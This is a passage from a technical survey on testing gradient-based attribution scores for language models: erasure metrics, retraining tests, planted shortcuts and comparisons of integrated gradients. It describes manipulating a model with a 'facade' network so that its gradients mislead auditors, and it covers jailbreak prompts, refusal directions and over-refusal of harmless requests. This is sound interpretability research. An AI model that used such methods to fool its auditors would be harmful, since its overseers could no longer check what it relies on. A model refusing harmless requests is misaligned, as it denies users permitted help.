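If we round up to whole tokens, the first four of ERASER's five cut-offs (1 to 20% of the tokens) select only "good", and the last (50%) selects three tokens. The AOPC for comprehensiveness is then (4 × 0.25 + 0.43)/5 = 0.286, and the AOPC for sufficiency is 0.082. ERASER's printed formula also counts a cut-off that removes nothing, which would lower the comprehensiveness score to 0.238.

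Other papers remove every token in turn and average over all removals, which gives a comprehensiveness of 0.396 for the same scores. For sufficiency, they remove the lowest-scored tokens first, which gives 0.116. AOPC figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the cut-offs match.

DeYoung and colleagues also tested random orderings for comparison. On film reviews with a BERT-based classifier, comprehensiveness was 0.142 for gradient scores and 0.058 for random ones.

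### Text with holes in it

Deleting "good" and "really" leaves "the movie was", which is unlike the reviews the classifier was trained on. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) used gradient-based scores to delete unimportant words one by one while the model's prediction stayed the same. People became less accurate on the reduced texts, while the models kept their original predictions. The paper attributes this to overconfidence and to sensitivity to small changes in the input. If a classifier gives 0.95 to almost any fragment, every method, even random scoring, gets a near-perfect sufficiency of about 0.

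Erasure scores can depend on a model's random starting weights as well as on what it learned, because erasure produces texts unlike those in training. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) raise this problem in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They are less convinced by the common objection that the output may have changed because the text looked strange, not because information was missing, since for a single trained model the removal is the only thing that changed. Suppose BERT learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and the test replaces the word with a mask. That training never included a mask, so the output for it depends largely on the random starting weights and other settings. If "good" gets 0.95 and the mask gets 0.90, comprehensiveness is 0.05. With another random seed, the mask might get 0.10 and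 comprehensiveness would be 0.85, although both models learned the same thing about "good".

Their remedy is to also train on masked texts. Each text appears twice in its batch, once intact and once with a random 50 to 95% of its tokens removed, with the same label both times. When a fragment has no useful words left, the model does best by predicting how common each class is, which is a sensible output when information is missing. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. Madsen and colleagues rely on the same idea in Steerling-8B.

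Some mismatch remains, because training removes tokens at random while the test removes the important ones. If a review has three sentiment words, masking each token with a probability of 10% hides all three only once in 1,000 times on average. Masking during training also can't help with a finished model that was trained without it.

### Retraining after removal

ROAR ("remove and retrain") can test scores from a finished model. It removes the top-scored tokens from all the training and test texts, trains a new model on what is left, and measures its accuracy. Because the new model is trained on texts with gaps, the gaps in the test texts are not a new kind of input. If accuracy falls more than it does after random removal, the scores located information the task needs.

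However, the new model can learn from words that the first one ignored. Suppose the original classifier relied only on "superb", but the same reviews also contain "excellent". Once "superb" is gone, the new model learns to use "excellent", so accuracy stays high and correct scores look wrong. Recursive ROAR, from *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, removes tokens in rounds and recomputes the scores with each retrained model, so the second round can remove "excellent". This reduces the redundancy problem but moves the test further from the original model. *EvalAttAI* (2023), which concerns image models, objects to retraining because the retrained model no longer has the parameters that the scores explain.

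ROAR also requires a training run for every method and removal fraction, and it can't assess the explanation of a single text. FRESH, which *Enjoy the Salience* (2021) describes, is the equivalent for sufficiency. It trains a new classifier on only the top-scored tokens, so it has the same weakness as the 2014 test on a fifth of each review's sentences, which is that a different model does the classifying.

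### Erasing with the method's own baseline

An erasure test has to replace the words it removes, and the replacement is often the attribution method's own baseline. Sanyal and Ren used padding both as the baseline for IG and DIG and as the replacement for words in their log-odds test. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) used the mask token in its tests and in five of the eight methods it compared. As with SIG, such a match can give a method an advantage. Repeating the test with a different replacement shows how much of the method's lead depends on the match.

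A prompt can also lose the information in a token without having a gap. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over all the tokens that could have stood in that position. Their score for a prompt token is

A = ln [P(response | prompt) / Σ_w P(w | rest of prompt) · P(response | prompt with w)]

where w runs over the vocabulary. They use Bayes' rule to get the first probability in the sum from the model's ordinary next-token probabilities. Suppose a response has a probability of 0.8 after "good", 0.1 after "bad" and 0.3 after "long", and the rest of the prompt makes these words 50, 30 and 20% likely. The average is 0.49, so "good" scores ln(0.8/0.49) = 0.49.

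Shilpika and colleagues propose this as an attribution score, but the same average could replace the mask in an erasure test. An exact sum would be slow because it needs a model run for every vocabulary entry. The test would also give a score near zero to a word that the context makes easy to predict, such as "box" in "think outside the box", even if the model used that word.

### Why scores from different models aren't comparable

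Edin and colleagues illustrate this with two linear models that each have four inputs, all equal to 1. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Even when the attribution scores are exactly correct for both, comprehensiveness is (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 1)/4 = 0.75 for the first and (0.7 + 0.9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.90 for the second. The second model's comprehensiveness is higher only because it relies on fewer inputs.

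The differences are large in real models. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa classifier and 0.8 for a BERT classifier, so 0.25 would be an excellent result for one and a poor result for the other. Edin and colleagues found 11 studies at leading conferences that had compared AOPC across models. Their correction rescales each text's result between the lowest and highest values that any removal order could produce:

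NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest)/(highest − lowest)

Trying every order to find these limits is feasible only for short texts. Just 12 tokens have 479 million orders, although 4,096 runs of the model would cover them all because the output depends only on which tokens are missing. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds orders one token at a time and keeps only the best few. This took about a minute for a 100-token text with BERT.

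Normalizing AOPC often changed which models looked most faithfully explained, but rarely changed which attribution method looked best for a given model. Across five datasets, the rank correlation between AOPC and its normalized version was 0.81 to 0.99 for methods, and as low as 0.25 for models. This problem therefore probably has little effect on comparisons of IG with other methods on one model, but it can undermine claims that a new training procedure makes a model "more explainable".

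### Redundant words

Suppose a model's output is 0.7 if either x₁ or x₂ is present, plus 0.3 if either x₃ or x₄ is present. Removing any single input changes nothing. Even the best removal order produces changes of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1, so comprehensiveness can't exceed 0.6. A test that removes one token at a time, such as the masking experiment by You and colleagues, would count any positive score for these inputs as an error.

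Another test, sensitivity-n, requires the scores of a group of tokens to add up to the change in output from removing the group. Edin and colleagues point out that this is impossible for two redundant words that together account for an output of 1. Removing either word alone changes nothing, so each must score 0, yet the two scores must add up to 1.

AOPC handles redundancy better because it removes tokens cumulatively. A method that ranks both "superb" and "excellent" near the top gets credit once both are removed, although the output doesn't change at a cut-off that falls between them. Testing every group of tokens would avoid this, but 20 tokens form more than a million groups. Hase and colleagues instead searched for the groups that gave the best sufficiency or comprehensiveness. With equal computing budgets, only their parallel local search consistently beat random search, and it also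 beat IG and LIME. Random search with the same budget is therefore a much tougher comparison than a single random order.

### Soft erasure

ERASER's measures treat all the tokens in r alike. A method that gives the top two words scores of 0.9 and 0.1 gets the same result at that cut-off as one that gives them 0.5 each. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, propose to erase part of each embedding, in proportion to the token's score. If aᵢ is the score of token i, on a scale from 0 to 1, the altered embedding is

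x′ᵢ = xᵢ ⊙ eᵢ

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and each entry of eᵢ is randomly 0 or 1. The probability of a 1 is aᵢ for sufficiency and 1 − aᵢ for comprehensiveness. For a token with a score of 0.25 and 768 dimensions, the sufficiency test keeps about 192 entries and the comprehensiveness test sets about 192 to zero.

Let Δ be the fall in probability after this change, counting any rise as 0, and let Δ₀ be the fall when every embedding is zero. The two measures then simplify to

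Soft-NS = 1 − Δ/Δ₀ (sufficiency) and Soft-NC = Δ/Δ₀ (comprehensiveness)

Higher is better for both. To validate the metrics, Zhao and Aletras measured how often each one gave a higher value to a method's actual scores than to random ones. This share was 0.529 for Soft-NC and 0.394 for ordinary comprehensiveness, and 0.462 for soft sufficiency and 0.349 for ordinary sufficiency. The soft versions do better, but choosing at random would give 0.5. Ties count against a metric, which may explain some of the low figures. Soft erasure also still gives the model unfamiliar inputs, since an embedding with a quarter of its entries set to zero doesn't correspond to any word.

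In 2024, Zhao and Shan adapted the metrics to generated text. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, describe a version that keeps or zeroes each token's whole embedding at random, with the score as the probability of keeping it (or, for comprehensiveness, of removing it). It then compares the next-token distributions before and after, p and p′, using the Hellinger distance

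H = √(½ Σⱼ (√pⱼ − √p′ⱼ)²)

which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. This distance replaces the fall in probability in both formulas. It has no direction, so the test counts a change that makes the original word more likely in the same way as one that makes it less likely.

### Methods that keep different amounts of text

Soft erasure has a serious loophole. A method that gives every token a score of 1 keeps the whole text in the sufficiency test and removes all of it in the comprehensiveness test, so it gets 1 on both measures without distinguishing between words. *Noiser* (2025), which proposes an attribution method for language models, adds the two measures to get its faithfulness score, so the constant method would get 2.

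Huang and Chan found the loophole's effect in practice. With Llama-3.1-8B on IMDB reviews, the uncorrected results included:

| Scores | Expected tokens kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| IG | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

Random scores beat every method on sufficiency except Grad-ELLM, because they kept the most text. (Value zeroing blanks a token's representation inside the model and measures the effect.)

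Their correction raises each score sᵢ to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π:

(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of tokens. Every method then keeps the same expected share of the text. Suppose one method gives two tokens scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.81 and 0.25. For a target of 0.7, α is 1 for the first method and 1/2 for the second, and both end up with 0.9 and 0.5. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

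The correction still depends on how each method scales its scores. If we halve the first method's scores to 0.45 and 0.25, correcting them to the same target gives about 0.77 and 0.63 instead of the original 0.9 and 0.5. The two tokens now look almost equally important, although halving changed neither their order nor their ratio.

On IMDB, the correction moved random scores from second place to last for Llama, and they were last for Mistral-7B too. Value zeroing, which had been last, came first for one model and second for the other. Averaged over five datasets, Grad-ELLM ranked seventh of nine methods on corrected sufficiency for both models, but first on corrected comprehensiveness.

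Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method. An attention layer's output is a weighted sum of one value vector vᵢ per token, so the product of this output with its gradient splits into a part for each token:

Hᵢ = ReLU(λᵢ · Σ_c w_c vᵢ_c)

Here w is the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to the attention output, and c runs over its dimensions. The weight λᵢ is the token's matching score, rescaled to between 0 and 1 instead of passed through the softmax. This gives more tokens a substantial score, which helps explain why Grad-ELLM did so well before the correction. The method then adds up Hᵢ over several layers. Because of the ReLU, no token can be scored as evidence against the output. Grad-ELLM took 0.32 seconds per review on Llama, compared with 6.45 for 16-step IG.

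Grad-ELLM's first place on comprehensiveness is weak evidence. For one model, it averaged 0.520, compared with 0.517 for DeepLIFT and 0.499 for random scores. For the other, it would have been fourth without BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions on which it scored 2.398. A value above 1 means that removing some of the text changed the output more than blanking all of it. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers for each model and dataset using results on these same metrics, while most of the other methods ran with default settings.

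The methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. It is unclear whether this is because the models need more context to do the task or because the methods rank the top tokens wrongly.

### Agreement with people and the limits of a perfect test

Faithfulness is separate from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. DeYoung and colleagues measured plausibility by how highly the scores ranked the words or sentences that annotators had marked as evidence. On film reviews, attention weights agreed best with the annotators (0.417), followed by gradients (0.385) and LIME (0.280). On comprehensiveness, the order was reversed, with 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for gradients and 0.129 for attention. The order also reversed on two of the other four datasets that used BERT, but on e-SNLI the two orders matched. Disagreement with annotators can even be a sign that the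 scores are faithful, for example if a classifier relies on a director's name, which people probably wouldn't mark as evidence.

Even without these faults, an erasure test could show only that, for a particular model and output, removing the tokens a method ranks highest changes the output more than removing other tokens does. With hard erasure, the result depends only on the order of the tokens. In the five-token review, scores of 0.30 for "good" and 0.10 for "really" would get the same AOPC as scores of 0.90 and 0.89, as long as the ranking stayed the same, so a good result is no evidence that "good" matters three times as much as "really". Checking that would require comparing the scores with the effect of masking each word, as You and colleagues did. Redundant words would also have to be masked together.

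## What tests have found about gradient scores for text

In one of the first broad comparisons on text, Atanasova and colleagues rated six attribution methods for classifiers on five properties, including faithfulness under masking and agreement with annotators. Gradient methods did best overall, but IG was not tested. Other studies from those years recommended other methods. Bastings and colleagues point out that nobody knew which tokens the models used, so each study had to choose a stand-in for the correct scores, such as human highlights or changes in probability.

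### Shortcuts planted in the training data

Bastings and colleagues got around this by training models whose decisive tokens they already knew. Real classifiers learn similar shortcuts. BERT models trained on IMDB, for example, largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". The protocol has five steps:

1. Invent tokens that never occur in the dataset, and a rule by which they determine the label.
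2. Insert them into copies of randomly chosen texts, label the copies by the rule, and add them to the training data, which makes it 20% larger.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Test both models on texts that all contain the shortcut.
5. Compute attribution scores for the first model and count how many of the planted tokens rank at the top.

They used three rules. In the simplest, a single token determines the label. In the second, that token determines the label only if another special token is also present. In the third, the label depends on which of two tokens comes first. For the two-token rules, they also put single special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the model couldn't treat every text with a special token as artificial.

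The fourth step gives good evidence that the models used the shortcuts. Models trained on the mixed data classified at least 99.7% of the shortcut texts correctly, while models trained on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing.

The table gives the precision of several methods on BERT, with the lowest, average and highest values over the nine combinations of dataset and rule:

| Method | Lowest | Average | Highest |
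|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.59 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| IG of the logit, mask baseline | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| IG of the probability, mask baseline, 1,000 steps | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| IG of the logit, padding baseline | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| IG of the probability, padding baseline | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.81 |

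The precision of integrated gradients ranged from 0.10 to 0.99, depending on the settings and the shortcut. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

Part of the gap between the gradient and IG comes from how each was reduced to a token score. The gradient scores in the top row are unsigned norms, while the IG scores are signed dot products. Gradient times input applies a dot product to that same gradient, and it had exactly the same precision as IG with a zero baseline. The experiment doesn't show how well the norm of IG's values would have done.

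Signed scores can also correctly rank a planted token low. Suppose "#1" on its own pushes the model towards label 1, but the order rule gives label 0 because "#0" came first. A correct signed score for label 0 could then be negative for "#1", which the test would count as a miss. This problem doesn't apply to the single-token rule, where IG from a zero baseline still got only 0.29 to 0.59.

On the LSTM, the methods ranked in the opposite order. The average precision was 0.88 for IG of the logit from a zero baseline, 0.82 for gradient times input and 0.61 for the gradient's L2 norm. A method that did well on an easy rule could also do poorly on a harder one. On IMDB, gradient times input fell from 1.00 for a single token to 0.35 when the token needed a second one beside it.

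For BERT, Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient's L2 norm over more complex methods when a simple combination of tokens might determine the label. More generally, they advise planting the kind of shortcut one suspects and checking which method finds it. This is sensible because their results cover only English two-class tasks and two types of model. The planted tokens were also new to BERT's vocabulary, so their embeddings had not been pre-trained, and ordinary words may behave differently.

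### Models altered to give misleading gradients

Someone could alter a model to hide what it relies on. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) merged a trained model with a second network, which they call a facade. They trained the facade to direct the gradients to irrelevant tokens, such as "the" and other stop words. The facade hardly affects the predictions, but its gradients are large enough to outweigh those of the original model. The merged models produced misleading heatmaps for sentiment analysis, inference between sentences and question answering.

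This is possible because a function can have tiny values but a steep slope. For example, 0.001 × sin(1000u) never exceeds 0.001, but its slope at u = 0 is 1. Suppose the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0), and we add this function to a model's output with u = x₁ − x₂. The output changes by at most 0.001, but the gradient rises by 1 for x₁ and falls by 1 for x₂.

IG has the same problem in this example. Since x₁ and x₂ are equal all along the straight path, IG's scores also shift by 1 and −1. These shifts cancel in the total, so the convergence delta doesn't reveal them. Masking either input and rerunning the model would measure its effect with an error of at most 0.002.

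Such a model takes deliberate work to build, so these results don't suggest that ordinary training produces misleading gradients. They matter to an auditor who receives a model from a company that wants it to pass the audit. The auditor should then check the gradient scores by changing the text and rerunning the model.

### Six generative models with 1 to 4 billion parameters

Liu and colleagues compared their Jacobian Scopes with IG and gradient times input on six models, two each from the LLaMA 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families. They used 1,000 passages from LAMBADA and 1,000 from IWSLT2017, a set of German TED talk texts with English translations. The attribution target was the final word of the passage or translation. IG used 20 steps from a zero baseline. Both IG and gradient times input used the L2 norm, so this comparison isolates the effect of averaging along a path better than the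 BERT results do.

The table shows AOPC after replacing the top-scored tokens with either zero vectors or padding embeddings. Higher is better, and GxI stands for gradient times input.

| Model and dataset | Zero: random | Zero: GxI | Zero: IG | Padding: random | Padding: GxI | Padding: IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1B, LAMBADA | 0.26 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 0.41 | 1.61 | 1.36 |
| LLaMA 1B, IWSLT | 0.30 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0.36 | 1.46 | 1.27 |
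| LLaMA 3B, LAMBADA | 0.23 | 1.12 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 1.32 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA 3B, IWSLT | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 1.02 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 1.5B, LAMBADA | 0.35 | 1.72 | 1.71 | 0.51 | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IWSLT | 0.25 | 1.35 | 1.36 | 0.43 | 2.09 | 2.08 |
| Qwen 3B, LAMBADA | 0.29 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.54 | 1.81 | 1.80 |
| Qwen 3B, IWSLT | 0.20 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.45 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Gemma 1B, LAMBADA | 0.42 | 1.56 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
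| Gemma 1B, IWSLT | 0.41 | 1.36 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Gemma 4B, LAMBADA | 0.29 | 1.70 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 4B, IWSLT | 0.18 | 1.17 | 1.34 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The printed formula adds up the fall in log-probability over cut-offs from 5 to 20% of tokens without dividing by the width of that range. If the code does the same, the average fall is nearly seven times each figure in the table, but the comparisons don't change.

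With zero vectors as the replacement, IG was clearly worse than gradient times input in six of the 12 rows, within 0.01 of it in five, and better in one. With padding, IG was clearly worse only in the four LLaMA rows and within 0.01 in the other eight. IG therefore does worse on LLaMA with either replacement. Its largest deficit, on Gemma 1B, disappears with padding, but that test is weak because neither method does much better than random in it.

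On Qwen, IG and gradient times input get almost identical results on both tests, similar to their identical precision on BERT. All three families use RMSNorm, so normalization alone can't explain why LLaMA and Qwen differ.

Liu and colleagues blame IG's weak results on the distortion near the zero baseline. Their clearest example is about 1% of the way along the path, but the benchmark's first step was at 5%, where a milder distortion may remain. Their conclusion that IG performs poorly for large language models is too broad for results from one baseline, one reduction and 20 steps. Starting IG from a padding embedding or another prompt would avoid the region near zero.

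In the zero-vector test, the plain gradient norm beat gradient times input in six rows, including all four for LLaMA, and lost in six, including all four for Qwen. So even among single-gradient methods, the better choice depends on the model.

Fisher Scope, which explains the whole distribution, and Temperature Scope, which explains the model's confidence, did slightly better than the others in most rows. Liu and colleagues report that a Scope significantly beat the best older method in 10 of the 12 settings, by 0.029 to 0.162. This comparison favours the Scopes a little, because Liu and colleagues compared the best of three Scopes with the best of two older gradient methods and chose both on the same passages they used for the significance tests.

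These two Scopes did surprisingly well, given that they don't use the target word. Liu and colleagues think the tokens that move the whole distribution are also the ones on which the likely predictions depend. A method can do well on this test by finding tokens that affect every prediction, so a high result is little evidence that its scores explain why the model preferred one word to another.

### HETA and its very large lead

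*HETA*, by Pramanik and colleagues, combines second derivatives with attention and masking. The score of token i is

HETAᵢ = Mᵢ · (β Sᵢ + γ Kᵢ)

Mᵢ is the token's share of the attention that reaches the predicted position through all the layers, weighted by the size of the vectors the token passes on. Sᵢ measures how strongly the log-probability curves at the token's embedding. The software estimates Sᵢ by multiplying the matrix of second derivatives by random vectors, which avoids storing the full matrix. Kᵢ is the KL divergence between the next-token distributions before and after masking the token. In the main experiments, β and γ were both 0.5.

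The first factor, M, can give an important token a low score. Suppose one token has M = 0.6, S = 0.5 and K = 0.2, and another has M = 0.1, S = 0.5 and K = 0.8. Masking the second token changes the distribution four times as much, but its HETA score is 0.065, compared with 0.21 for the first. This factor is an odd choice because Pramanik and colleagues argue that attention is an unreliable guide to influence.

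They tested four models with soft comprehensiveness and sufficiency. These are the comprehensiveness scores on LongRA, which tests links between related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo" across distracting sentences:

| Model | HETA | ReAgent | PML | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.1 | 1.66 | 2.05 | 1.20 |
| GPT-J 6B | 10.3 | 1.68 | 2.05 | 1.87 |
| Phi-3 14B | 10.8 | 1.66 | 2.15 | 1.95 |
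| Llama-3.1 70B | 9.9 | 1.55 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

ReAgent treats the model as a black box, and PML matches the internal vectors of answer tokens with those of earlier tokens. The paper describes ReAgent as consistently ranking second, but its own results contradict this. On GPT-J, PML and IG both beat ReAgent on LongRA, and IG beat it in five of the six combinations of dataset and measure.

The drop in IG's comprehensiveness from 1.87 on GPT-J to 0.13 on Llama is not yet good evidence that IG fails on large models. On Llama, IG scores 0.13 on all three datasets, PML scores 0.15 on all three, and attention rollout scores −1.48 on all three. Three methods are unlikely to each repeat a score to two decimal places on three different datasets, so a mistake in the evaluation or the table is a real possibility.

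Soft comprehensiveness in its original form can't be negative, so Pramanik and colleagues must have used a different scale, and it is unclear what a lead of 10 to 2 means. The results on their own dataset are even harder to accept. Each of its 2,000 texts joins an irrelevant story passage to a science passage that contains the answer, and the measure is the share of the score on the relevant science tokens minus the share on the story. HETA's scores are never negative and the shares add up to 1, so the difference can't exceed 1, but the paper reports 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA.

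HETA's use of masking doesn't seem to explain most of its lead, although an erasure test might be expected to favour a method that masks each token and measures the change in the distribution. In a comparison on GPT-J, the masking term alone scored 2.23, the second derivatives alone 2.89, the attention factor alone 3.12, and the full method 9.78. The score for masking alone is still higher than the average of every rival method on the three benchmark datasets, including IG at about 1.6, which would make simple masking a strong competitor. But the two sets of figures may not be comparable, because HETA's own average over those datasets is 7.8, not 9.78.

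Until someone reproduces these results, they are weak evidence for HETA and for IG's failure at 70 billion parameters.

### Results in IG's favour

Signed IG scores have done better in some tests that use the signs. *GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses IG to steer a model, which means changing its internal activations while it generates text. The method computes IG for the log-probability of a preferred answer minus that of a worse one, using only five steps, and adds up the values for each token. It selects the three most positive and the three most negative tokens, replaces each group with the baseline, and records how the internal activations change over 50 examples. It then combines the main directions of change into a vector and adds that vector to the activations during generation.

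On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, steering raised the multiple-choice accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 34.15% to 47.37%. The best rival method reached 44.62%. Nguyen and colleagues report that IG did better than the other attribution methods they tried. They prefer it to a plain gradient because it is less vulnerable to saturation and satisfies the axioms.

Their erasure check is more direct evidence about the scores. In both an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, removing the most negative tokens increased the model's preference for the better answer, and removing the most positive ones reduced it. The scores therefore identified the direction of an effect, which the norms Liu and colleagues tested can't do.

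Steering can succeed with inaccurate scores because errors on individual tokens can average out over 50 examples. Five steps are too few to expect completeness in most models. Attribution methods that give different scores can also perform equally well on a later task. In Wang and Atanasova's study, for example, feedback from attention weights improved models' explanations as much as feedback from IG.

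The direct comparisons also give conflicting results. In Achtibat and colleagues' Wikipedia test, IG did far better than gradient times input. That test also removed tokens from the lowest score upwards, so methods scored better if they identified unimportant tokens, which Liu and colleagues' test does not measure. In Huang and Chan's 2026 test on Llama-3.1-8B, IG and the plain gradient scored almost the same on uncorrected sufficiency. The ranking of IG and single-gradient methods varies across these studies, and results for one reduction or model family do not reliably hold for another.

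### An impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods satisfying completeness and linearity, including IG and SHAP, can be no better than random guessing at answering some questions about a model, such as whether a small increase in an input would raise the output. Better baselines and more steps can't remove this limit on IG.

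When a user reads the scores to answer a yes-or-no question, the rate of correct answers when the truth is yes and the rate when the truth is no add up to at most 1 in the worst case over the possible models. Always guessing "yes" also reaches a total of 1 (1 + 0), as does tossing a coin (½ + ½).

Two functions of one input illustrate the idea behind the proof, with the baseline at 0 and the input at 1. Function A is a straight line, A(x) = x. Function B rises to 2 at x = 0.5 and then falls along the line 3 − 2x. Both equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness gives the input a score of 1 in both cases. But increasing x slightly from 1 raises A and lowers B. Anyone predicting the direction of that change from the score alone must give the same answer for both functions, and will be wrong about one of them. With several inputs, linearity allows the same construction for each,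 so the scores of the other inputs don't help.

The theorem's three main conditions are that the method is complete and linear, that the user relies on the scores without running the model on other inputs, and that the set of possible models is rich enough to include functions like A and B. Neural networks easily meet the last condition.

The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients because they aren't complete, and at x = 1 they correctly distinguish A from B. But they can't be used to answer questions about larger changes. Pramanik and colleagues give the example f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), whose gradient is zero at (0, 0) even though the output rises to 0.1 at (2.1, 0).

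One reply to the theorem is that it concerns the worst case. If a trained model is close to linear between the baseline and the input and a little beyond, it resembles A and the score gives the right answer. This is a reasonable defence, but we can't tell from the score alone whether the model is close to linear there.

A second reply is that IG was designed for a different question. For A and B, the score correctly gives the change in output between the baseline and the input. This is the effect of removing the input, as long as the baseline is a good stand-in for its absence. When several inputs interact, IG divides their joint effect among them, so a single token's score can no longer be read this way.

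Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first defining the question, then evaluating the model repeatedly on the changes that the question concerns. Suppose "good" lies at 1 in the example and "great" at 1.2. Replacing "good" with "great" raises model A's output from 1 to 1.2 and lowers model B's from 1 to 0.6. IG gives "good" the same score in both models, but running each model once on the edited text shows whether its output rises or falls.

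## Explaining refusals and jailbreak prompts with gradient scores

A refusal is a response in which a model declines to do what the user asked. A jailbreak prompt is written to make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Attribution scores can estimate how much each prompt token pushed the model towards refusing or complying. No single output of the model represents refusal, so one must first choose a number to measure it.

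### Four targets for a refusal

| Target | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| First refusal token | Probability that the response opens with a typical refusal token | Many answers open with the same token |
| Whole refusal | Log-probability of a fixed phrase such as "I can't" | Misses other wordings |
| Refusal minus compliance | Log-probability of a refusal phrase minus that of a compliant one | Depends on both phrases |
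| Refusal direction | Projection of an internal vector on a direction linked to refusal | Describes an internal state, not the response |

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) uses the first target. It collects tokens that often open responses to harmful prompts but not to harmless ones, and it needs a separate list for each language. The English list includes "I", which is a poor indicator because "I can't" and "I can" both start with it.

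A longer phrase is more specific but covers fewer refusals. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the log-probability of "I can't" in Llama-3.2-3B as its target. The phrase accounts for about 88% of the refusals among 11,000 labelled responses, but given one refused and one answered prompt, its log-probability is higher for the refused one only about 76% of the time.

Different wordings of a refusal can also distort the scores. Suppose a model opens its response with "I can't" with probability 0.6 and "I'm sorry" with probability 0.2, and adding "please" to the prompt changes these to 0.3 and 0.5. The log-probability of "I can't" falls by 0.69, so "please" seems to work against refusal, although the two probabilities still add up to 0.8. Summing the probabilities of all known refusal phrases before taking the logarithm avoids this error.

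A refusal-minus-compliance target, like other contrastive targets, depends on which two phrases one compares. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that contrasting two output tokens often identified irrelevant internal features. It therefore considered only features aligned with the model's refusal direction.

Researchers usually find this direction by subtracting the average internal vector for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, at a chosen layer and position. The attribution target is the dot product v · h, where v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the vector for the prompt being explained. This works for any wording or language, but the direction may also reflect other differences between the two sets of prompts, such as their topics.

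Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, reduced this problem by using matched words. They appended 24 alarming words and 24 neutral ones of similar length to the same 96 prompts, and averaged the differences in the internal vectors just before the response to get a direction. In Qwen3.5-4B, the shift along this direction correlated at 0.65 with the change in refusals, on prompts and words not used to find the direction. Adding half the average shift to the model's internal vectors raised refusals on 256 harmless prompts by 5.8 percentage points, so the direction affects behaviour as well as predicting it. They measured the effects of words by editing the text, but a gradient method could use the projection onto this direction as its target.

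### Refusals that come late

Measuring any of the four targets only at the start of the response can miss a late refusal. A model may answer two parts of a question and decline the third. It may also open with "I can't" and then answer anyway. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) count the second case as a partial refusal, along with irrelevant and ambiguous answers. Partial refusals made up 8.3% of DeepSeek-Coder's responses to their harmless prompts.

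When a model reasons in writing before it answers, gradient scores computed before the reasoning starts could explain a refusal that never comes. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe, a small classifier applied to internal vectors, to track how strongly such models were heading towards a refusal. The probe's refusal signal fell sharply at the end of the reasoning, and a small fraction of attention heads lowered it.

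For a single refused prompt, it is best to find where the refusal begins in the actual response and explain the difference between refusing and complying at that point. The scores should also cover the earlier response tokens, since the refusal may depend on the model's own reasoning. The projection is more useful for comparing many prompts or languages. With either target, the way to check the scores is to edit the prompt, generate several new responses and count the refusals.

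### A harmless prompt with an alarming word

Models sometimes refuse harmless requests because they contain an alarming word. This is called over-refusal. Suppose a chat model often refuses the question "How do I kill a frozen process on my laptop?" The target is the log-probability of a refusal phrase minus that of a compliant one. In this example, with invented numbers, the target is 0.5 for the question and −0.3 for a baseline that blanks the words but keeps the chat template. The IG scores are 2.6 for "kill", −1.2 for "process", −0.6 for "laptop" and 0 for the other words. They sum to 0.8, the difference between the two target values, as completeness requires.

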